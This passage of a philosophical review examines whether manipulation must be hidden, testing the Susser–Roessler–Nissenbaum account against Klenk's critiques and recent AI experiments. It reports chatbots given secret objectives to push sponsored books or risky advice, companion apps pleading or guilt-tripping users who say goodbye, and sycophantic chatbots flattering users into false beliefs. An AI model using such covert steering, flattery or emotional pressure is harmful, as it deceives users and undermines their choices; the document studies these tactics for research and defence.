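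Klenk considers a similar repair, defining manipulation as attempted hidden influence. He agrees that it would solve the problems about luck and blame, but says that Susser and colleagues reject it. He relies on their remark that a manipulator succeeds only if the target is unaware, and does not address what they say about attempted covertness in the same paragraph. He also does not discuss the Georgetown paper's definition of manipulative practices, which largely solves the same problems without redefining manipulation.

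The argument about blame is weak for a different reason. People who could have prevented a wrong are not usually responsible for it, and someone who forgets to lock the door is still the burglar's victim. The shorter paper also counts an influence as covert only if the target could not easily have become aware of it. That excludes victims who merely failed to pay attention, but it is little better to imply that whoever took advantage of their inattention did not manipulate them.

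Klenk's prediction doesn't match the policies proposed by Susser and colleagues. They want to promote awareness, but they also want limits on surveillance, which would restrict companies rather than educate users.

Still, the notion of manipulative practices does not fully answer Klenk's worry. Suppose the public learns to recognise a trick, such as advertisements that look like news. A reasonable person would then no longer expect the trick to fool many people, so a company that keeps using it might no longer be engaging in a manipulative practice, although its behaviour hasn't changed. Whether the company does wrong would again depend on how alert its targets are, though the targets are now the public as a whole. The notion also doesn't help with Gorin's colleague, since nobody would expect open temptation to influence someone secretly.

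### Manipulation as indifference

Klenk proposes that a person M acts manipulatively towards S if M tries to get S to do, think or feel something by some method, and disregards whether that method reveals to S any reasons S may have to do so. Whether M is manipulative depends on why M chose the method. A salesman who sincerely believes that a car suits his customer is still manipulative if he would have used the same pitch whether or not it showed the customer why the car suits him.

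Klenk says that all his counterexamples count as manipulation under this definition. He is clearly right about the colleague, who wants a relapse and will use whatever brings it about, and about advertisers who choose advertisements only because they sell. Mike's case is harder, because his fear is arguably a reason for Janice to stay at home. By Klenk's definition, Mike manipulates her if he mentions his fear only because guilt works on her, but not if he mentions it because he wants her to take it into account, and Barnhill's description of the case fits either motive.

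The definition also changes the verdict on the friends who secretly posted articles about alcohol and weight. Despite the secrecy, they were not manipulative if they chose the articles because the articles set out good reasons not to drink. Conversely, Klenk counts a politician as manipulative if she gives voters sound arguments only because arguments happen to win votes. Klenk (2024) takes this example from Gorin and uses it in *Rethinking Manipulation* to show that manipulators can offer good reasons.

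A drawback of this view is that it counts a great deal of ordinary behaviour as manipulative. Klenk accepts that it covers many sales and much of what parents do with small children, and he doesn't mind, because he thinks manipulation is often permissible. He also allows that coercion may be a form of manipulation. Yet he had praised the covertness thesis for keeping the two apart, and had warned that anyone who gave it up would need another way to do so. His answer is that coercion involves something extra, such as force. That distinguishes coercion from other manipulation, but it gives up the contrast Susser and colleagues wanted between being used and being played.

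By 2024 Klenk had renamed his theory the "indifference view", because "careless" suggested that manipulators are lazy, when many plan meticulously. He also admits that he still has to explain what it means to reveal reasons, and that his theory may imply that too many AI systems are manipulative.

Susser and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to Klenk. Other recent writers mostly treat hiddenness as typical of manipulation rather than essential to it. In *Manipulation*, Noggle (2025) holds that all ordinary manipulation induces mistakes, and the publisher's list of examples includes nagging and emotional blackmail, which are rarely secret. *Defining Manipulation* (2025) stays close to Sunstein in defining manipulation as influence that does not respect a person's capacity for reflective choice, and it treats covert influence as one common way of failing to respect that capacity.

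AI researchers are divided over whether manipulation must be hidden. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) cites Susser and colleagues for the idea that manipulation is hidden, but does not require every manipulative act to have all the features it lists. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) says only that manipulation "often operates covertly". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is closer to the 2019 papers, since it describes manipulation as influencing someone without their full awareness or understanding.

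### The Breakthrough app

Klenk had already criticised the other half of the account, the link between manipulation and autonomy. In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, Klenk and Hancock (2019) argue that Susser and colleagues make loss of autonomy part of the concept of manipulation, just as being unmarried is part of the concept of a bachelor. Klenk and Hancock think we have to examine actual cases to find out whether manipulation undermines autonomy.

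Klenk and Hancock are right that Susser and colleagues usually treat the connection between manipulation and violated autonomy as necessary. In their shorter paper, Susser and colleagues state flatly that manipulation violates its target's autonomy and always carries a harm. But Klenk and Hancock misread one passage they use as support. They say that Susser and colleagues define manipulation as stopping people from slowing down, reflecting and making informed choices. In the original, the words about slowing down, reflecting and making informed choices describe what nutrition labels encourage shoppers to do, and are not part of the definition.

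Klenk and Hancock's counterexample is an imaginary app called Breakthrough. Its creator, Johannes, values autonomy above everything and wants to free people from social convention. The app reminds users of their goals, points out where other people's expectations may have shaped them, and prompts users to reconsider. Cordula, an avid user, eventually stops seeing several old friends because the friendships seem merely conventional, and concentrates on training for a triathlon. She has thought about these changes and endorses them, so Klenk and Hancock consider her autonomous. But they also think the app has an overpowering and illegitimate influence on her and seems to be manipulating her.

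The app's influence on Cordula is not hidden. She chose the app to change how she makes decisions, and it tells her what it is doing. She may not know how its algorithm decides what counts as a good reason, but Susser and colleagues don't require people to understand how an influence works. They would say that the app does not manipulate her, so the example does not show that a person can be manipulated and still autonomous. It refutes them only if we already reject their definition of manipulation. Klenk and Hancock raise the question of covertness in a footnote and set it aside as unimportant to their argument, but their argument depends on whether manipulation must be covert.

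We can repair the example by hiding the app's influence. Suppose the app secretly delays messages from Cordula's friends so that she drifts away from them and then, on reflection, decides that she never liked them much. Her decision is now much less clearly autonomous, because she thinks her friends lost interest and would probably be furious to learn the truth.

Klenk and Hancock have a better argument that doesn't rely on the app. When someone endorses an action, we can ask how she came to endorse it, then whether her grounds for endorsing it were her own, and so on without end. She could have been manipulated at any point. If autonomy required a history entirely free of manipulation, nobody would have it. Suppose covert advertising made Cordula value independence at sixteen, and she has since examined that value many times and kept it. It would be strange to deny that her decisions at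 forty are her own.

Susser and colleagues could accept this and say that the advertiser violated her autonomy at sixteen, when she could not have endorsed what was influencing her, even though she has since made the value her own. This reply treats the violation as an event rather than a lasting loss, which fits their claim that every act of manipulation does some harm. But it is harder to square with their larger fear that manipulation leaves people unable to govern themselves, because whether many small violations have that effect depends on what happens to people over time.

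Klenk and Hancock are right to ask for evidence on that question. They suggest studying the experiences that make people feel technology has compromised their autonomy. But such studies would miss the cases that worry Susser and colleagues most, because people who never notice an influence can't report how it felt.

### Tactics that nobody chose

On the Georgetown paper's account, a manipulator must intend the influence to be hidden. This requirement is hard to apply to software that learns by trial and error. A system might test thousands of advertisements and keep those that get the most clicks. If advertisements disguised as news do best, the system will end up showing them, although nobody decided to disguise anything.

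In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll and colleagues (2023) focus on cases like this, in which a system behaves manipulatively without any human intending it to. Language models, for instance, learn from human writing, which contains plenty of manipulation. Carroll and colleagues analyse such behaviour along four axes: incentives, intent, harm and covertness.

The definition can keep intention if we attribute it to the machine in a sense that doesn't require a mind. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) quotes a proposal that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. A stricter test in the same paper requires that the system had other actions available, can recognise the outcome, predicts that its action will lead to it, and gains from it. The imaginary advertising system might count as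 intending clicks under this test. But it has no information about whether readers realise they are looking at an advertisement, so it can't be said to intend the disguise, which is what Susser and colleagues' definition is about.

Pepp, Sterken, McKeever and colleagues (2022), in *Manipulative machines*, try to explain manipulation without any appeal to intentions. Some theories, including Barnhill's and Wood's, define manipulation by the kind of influence it is, with little reference to the manipulator's state of mind. Pepp and colleagues point out that these theories count too much as manipulation. A superstitious woman who mistakes a streak of mud for a crack in the pavement may feel afraid and change her step. The mud has given her a false belief and an unwarranted fear, but it hasn't manipulated her.

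They therefore add that an influence is manipulation only if the behaviour that produces it occurs partly because it tends to have that influence. The mud fails this condition because its power to frighten people doesn't explain why it looks like a crack. Facebook's algorithm meets it because the algorithm shows people advertisements they are likely to click, and that likelihood depends on how the advertisements affect what people want and decide. The condition also covers people who manipulate without realising it. In an example of Kate Manne's, a woman gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. She has no conscious wish to make them feel guilty, but she gives the presents partly because they have that effect.

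Pepp and colleagues allow that "manipulation" may not already have this meaning, and that calling machines manipulative may just be a useful way of talking, as when we say that a thermometer tells us the temperature. They tentatively prefer to ask what we need the concept for and to revise it accordingly. They argue that if the purpose is to identify and restrain things that systematically lead people astray, a definition that depends on intentions serves it badly, because regulators would have to make unreliable judgments about what someone intended.

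Susser and colleagues could borrow this condition and count a hidden influence as manipulation if it persists partly because it is hidden. Disguised advertisements would qualify, since the system keeps them because readers mistake them for news, but bad lighting that happens to make shoppers impatient would not. This would still exclude accidents, which was much of the reason for requiring intention. It would give up the idea that manipulation needs a manipulator, but a reader who discovered that a system had selected the disguise by testing it on millions of people would probably still feel manipulated.

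Klenk's later work similarly replaces the manipulator's aim with the function of the influence. A website that makes subscriptions hard to cancel has the function of keeping customers locked in, whatever its designers intended. He considers YouTube's recommendations manipulative because the system does not select videos to show viewers their reasons for watching. The hidden-influence account is more discriminating here, since it would not call a recommender manipulative if its users understood well enough what it was doing. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) still includes intention, defining manipulation as "deliberately" circumventing or depreciating someone's capacity to reason.

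The conservative reply is that the people who design or deploy a system supply the intention. Pepp and colleagues suggest in a note that Facebook's power to waste people's time might come from whoever designed it to do that. The reply works when designers choose the tactic themselves, as Uber did with its female personas, but it works less well when a system has learned the tactic, because the company may have intended only the result. Klenk cites Sean Parker, Facebook's former president, who said that its founders knew they were exploiting a weakness in human psychology, but argues that even then the link between that intention and the influence on any particular user is tenuous. A company can also intend to hold people's attention without intending to hide how it does so.

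The reply is stronger once a company finds out what its system is doing and leaves it running, because the company then knowingly relies on the concealment, which is close to intending it. A company that deliberately avoids finding out would not meet the definition of manipulation, but it could still be engaging in a manipulative practice if a reasonable person in its position should have expected the system to learn to deceive.

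## The account applied to chatbots and language models

Suppose you ask a chatbot to recommend a novel. It praises one and passes quickly over the others, without mentioning that the publisher is paying for this. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) points out that we must specify what has to stay hidden before we can apply the hidden-influence account to such systems. It could be the fact that a machine produced the text, the intended outcome of the influence, or the psychological mechanism through which the influence works.

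### What a chatbot would have to hide

Judging manipulation by whether the machine's role is hidden seems to give the wrong verdict in two cases. A chatbot's recommendation wouldn't be manipulative even if someone had secretly paid for it, because you know you are talking to a chatbot. But a doctor would be manipulating her patients if she drafted an accurate leaflet with a language model and didn't mention it.

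If the aim is what matters, the recommendation is manipulative, because you think the chatbot is meant to find a book you will like when it is meant to sell you this one. A clear notice about the payment would solve the problem.

If the psychological method matters too, a notice that the publisher is paying may not be enough. The chatbot could give that notice and still describe every other novel in one flat sentence to make the sponsored one look better. You would know which novel it was promoting, but not how. But few people know how good writing influences them, so this standard, taken strictly, would make nearly all skilful persuasion manipulative.

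Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum were not writing about chatbots, but their 2019 papers suggest a compromise. On their account, an influence is not hidden if people understand it roughly. Smokers lacked even a rough understanding in the case of the bought cigarette warnings, because they were wrong about whose purpose the pictures served. So the aim matters most, and the method matters when it undermines an assumption people normally rely on. The machine's role matters only when someone takes the machine for a person. A user who asks the chatbot to compare the novels probably assumes that the comparison is fair, and a "Sponsored" label might not correct that assumption.

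Klenk thinks the hiddenness criterion is both too broad and too narrow, regardless of what has to be hidden. It is too broad because many of our decisions come from mental processes we are not conscious of, and these often seem legitimate. This objection largely doesn't apply to Susser and colleagues' account, which requires someone else to have hidden the influence on purpose.

The hidden-influence account misses some cases of manipulation. An estate agent can manipulate buyers by baking cookies before a viewing, even if the buyers know why the house smells homely. Klenk also imagines a health app that looks at a user's recent purchases and tells them they should be ashamed of ordering a particular meal. The shaming is open, but the user may not realise that the app has looked at their purchases. On the hidden-influence account, whether the message is manipulative could depend on whether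 the user realises this, which seems to miss much of what is wrong with the message.

### An experiment with undisclosed sponsors

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested a case very close to that of the novel. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose one book, which the readers expected to receive, from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so a reader choosing at random would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models.

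| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

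Participants named the books they thought the chatbot was promoting. The detection score is the average share of those books that were sponsored, with a zero for anyone who noticed no bias. Only 22.3% of participants who talked to the unlabelled persuading chatbot noticed any bias, and 14.6% did when the chatbot was instructed to hide what it was doing.

Secrecy does not explain why the chatbot was persuasive. The search page concealed the sponsorship just as completely, yet its users chose sponsored books barely more often than chance. Instructing the chatbot to be covert also made it less persuasive. How the models described the other books seems to have mattered more. They added caveats about those books or described them flatly, and sponsored books did best in conversations where the models did this most. The models exaggerated a good deal but rarely made outright false claims, which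 fits Susser and colleagues' point that a manipulator need not lie.

The labels made little difference. The fall from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant, although the data are consistent with a real drop of about ten points, and Salvi and colleagues tested the labelled version in a separate study a few weeks later. If manipulation requires only a hidden aim, the labelled chatbot was not manipulating anyone, even though it did nearly as well as the unlabelled one.

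Some evidence suggests that the labels left something hidden. Participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead, and at first they kept it at similar rates in every group. After the researchers explained the experiment and identified the sponsored books, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in all three persuasion groups, including the one that had seen the labels. Salvi and colleagues suggest that a label marks a book as sponsored without showing that the chatbot's whole argument is a sales pitch.

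Most people who had kept their book still kept it after the explanation. Susser and colleagues expect people to feel alienated from a choice when they learn of the hidden influence behind it, but few people here felt this strongly enough to give up the book, perhaps because not much was at stake.

### Hidden aims in AI research

Some AI researchers in effect treat the aim of the influence as what must be hidden. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Jocelyn Shen and colleagues draw on Susser's work to identify three main signs of manipulation: hiddenness, the exploitation of vulnerabilities, and targeting. The Georgetown paper lists the same three as typical of manipulative practices. For Shen and colleagues, hiddenness means pursuing an undisclosed objective that the user has not agreed to and has no reason to suspect.

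Shen and colleagues gave GPT-4o secret objectives in conversations with 1,035 people in the US and UK who asked it for everyday advice. For example, someone who asked whether mental health apps help people might get a model secretly instructed to promote paid ones. In other conditions, the secret objective was benign. Shen and colleagues treat whether such steering is wrong as a separate question, while Susser and colleagues think manipulation always harms autonomy at least somewhat.

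Shen and colleagues also applied nine measures from existing tools for analysing manipulative or persuasive language to these conversations. Only one correlated significantly with how far people's beliefs moved, and the correlation was weak (0.14). The tools may still detect manipulation, since detecting it doesn't require predicting its effect. But Klenk gives a reason to doubt that wording alone could ever reveal manipulation. "You promised to give it to me!" may be a guilt trip or a fair reminder, depending on why someone says it.

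In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Canfer Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind do not require manipulation to be covert. They cite Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, but their definition concerns the target's capacity to reason. They base it on a 2024 framework, co-written by Susser, Seliem El-Sayed and others, that treats manipulation as a kind of persuasion, whereas the 2019 papers had distinguished the two.

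The DeepMind experiments involved 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Two groups discussed public policy, finance or health with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a covert goal, such as getting them to support a policy. In one of these groups, the model also had instructions to use manipulative tactics. A third group read one-sided information cards instead. The researchers counted eight tactics, including false promises, false urgency, and appeals to fear and guilt, and an appeal to guilt counts even if the user fully recognizes it.

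In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained at least one tactic when it had instructions to use them, compared with 8.8% when it didn't. Yet the two groups of participants often did not differ significantly in how many changed their beliefs or acted on them, and people who received appeals to guilt or fear were less likely to shift toward the position the model argued for. Compared with the cards, the model was most effective in finance and least effective in health.

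*The Hidden Puppet Master* cites a similar result from Sahand Sabour and colleagues, who found in 2025 that a covert incentive alone was nearly as effective as explicit psychological strategies. No version of Gemini in the DeepMind experiments announced its goal, so those experiments can't show how much the concealment contributed.

### Companion apps that resist goodbyes

Companion apps offer friendship or romance with a chatbot, and some plead with users who try to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had GPT-4o play the user and say goodbye 200 times to each of six popular apps. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies used what the researchers call emotional manipulation, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. They found none in the replies from the sixth, a wellness app called Flourish.

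They then tested five of these tactics on 1,161 American adults, who talked to a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes before saying goodbye. When Jessie replied neutrally to the goodbye, people sent an average of 0.23 more messages. All five tactics increased this number, but the hidden-influence account treats them differently.

The most effective reply was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." People who received it sent 3.6 further messages on average and stayed for 98 seconds, compared with 16 seconds after the neutral reply. The reply is the best candidate for manipulation on the account because it looks like an afterthought, but its purpose is to stop the user leaving.

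"I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" drew an average of 0.93 messages. The chatbot presumably doesn't need anyone, so if the user believes the message, it is deception and therefore manipulation. Many participants evidently did not believe it, and one told the chatbot, Jessie, that it was about to stop existing. Regular users may be more susceptible. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) mentions an earlier finding by De Freitas that about half of Replika's users have romantic relationships with their companions.

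Two other replies, which complained that the user was leaving too soon or had not answered a question, produced 0.98 and 1.46 messages. Both apply pressure openly, as Janice's father did when he guilt-tripped her, so they would not count as manipulation under the account. In the last reply, Jessie pretended to grab the user's arm and said "No, you're not going", which produced 1.59 messages. This isn't hidden either, and it isn't coercion, because the user could end the conversation by clicking a button.

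A sixth tactic, which appeared in the apps but not in this experiment, was to continue the conversation as if the user had not said goodbye. The tactic would be hidden if a company designed it to look like a misunderstanding.

De Freitas and colleagues showed another 1,137 people one of these exchanges each, and they rated all five tactics as more manipulative than a neutral reply. These people only read the exchange, but some participants in the live chats complained on Reddit that Jessie had been "clingy" and "possessive". So people readily apply the word "manipulative" to pressure in plain view. This counts against the hidden-influence account as a description of how people use the word, though Susser and colleagues could still say that hidden influence deserves a separate name.

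The readers' other answers fit the account better. On a 100-point scale of how inclined they were to stop using the app, the plea about needing the user scored 70 and the pretend grab 74, compared with 46 for the neutral reply. The "one more thing" reply scored 43, not significantly different from neutral. The tactic that kept people longest was also among those they minded least, as we might expect if people have trouble objecting to an influence they don't recognise. But the researchers tested only one message of each kind, and an offer of news may be more interesting than a complaint.

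Every one of these replies may also conceal the company's interest in keeping people on the app, since most of these apps earn money from advertisements or subscriptions. A user who takes the pleading as part of the character may not connect it with revenue. If that is enough to make an influence hidden, all the tactics could be manipulation, provided that somebody intended the concealment. The replies appeared after only four exchanges, so they seem to be default behaviour, but that doesn't show whether anyone at the companies chose them.

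### Whether knowing about the influence helps

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum claim that an influence we know about becomes an ordinary part of our deliberation. Such an influence can still succeed, since we may weigh it and go along with it. But the participants who wrote back to Jessie show that people can be aware of an influence and still not fully control how they respond. About three quarters of the replies that De Freitas and colleagues examined repeated that the person wanted to leave, and many people kept answering out of politeness. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed.

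Telling people that AI wrote a message appears to do little to make it less persuasive. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-generated message about a public policy. The researchers told some that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference to this effect, although nearly everyone who saw a label believed it. Earlier results were mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of such studies, includes one in which people found arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as AI-generated.

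Explaining the aim and the method seems to help much more. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Kynnedy Smith and colleagues define AI manipulation as covert steering towards a hidden objective. They had 488 Americans seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful secret objective, such as pushing someone towards risky investments. About half saw a warning after the third reply, along with tags on manipulative messages. Clicking on a message showed which phrase was manipulative, how it might work and what hidden objective it might serve.

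People without the warnings moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's objective on a 100-point scale, compared with 3.3 points for people with them. Susser and colleagues hoped awareness would have roughly this effect. However, some participants may have reported less change because the interface had told them the chatbot was manipulative. The study also doesn't identify which part of the interface helped, and its task was too different from choosing a book to explain why the "Sponsored" labels did so little.

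The warnings also relied on information that a real manipulator would not supply, because Smith and colleagues took them from the chatbot's own plan for each reply. Two human readers who tried to identify the tactics from the text alone agreed only moderately with each other, and a language model hardly agreed with them at all.

A general warning may be less useful, according to a computer simulation with no human participants. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) modelled a perfectly rational user who starts undecided between a true and a false belief. In each of 100 rounds, she voices an opinion and the chatbot reports a piece of evidence. Sometimes the chatbot picks the evidence impartially, and sometimes it reports whatever real or invented evidence best supports the opinion she has just voiced.

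Each honest piece of evidence is 1.5 times as likely to appear if the belief it supports is true as if the other belief is true. A user who trusts the chatbot therefore becomes 99% sure of the falsehood once misleading reports outnumber accurate ones by twelve, because the twelve extra reports multiply the odds she gives it by 1.5 to the power of 12, or about 130. This happened in half of the simulated conversations in which the chatbot always flattered her.

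Chandra and colleagues then told the user how the chatbot might flatter her, but left her to work out how often it did. She was badly misled much less often, but when 10% to 50% of the replies were flattery, it still happened more often than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, she could easily detect the flattery. She found it harder to detect when the chatbot reported only true facts but chose them to please her, and this chatbot continued to mislead her at higher rates of flattery.

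This user takes the chatbot's influence into account as well as anyone could, so awareness can make the influence part of her deliberation without protecting her from it. She knows the chatbot flatters people but can't tell whether it is flattering her now. The teenagers in the Facebook case were in a similar position if they knew that the company tracked them but not why a particular advertisement had appeared. The DISARM warnings, by contrast, identified particular messages.
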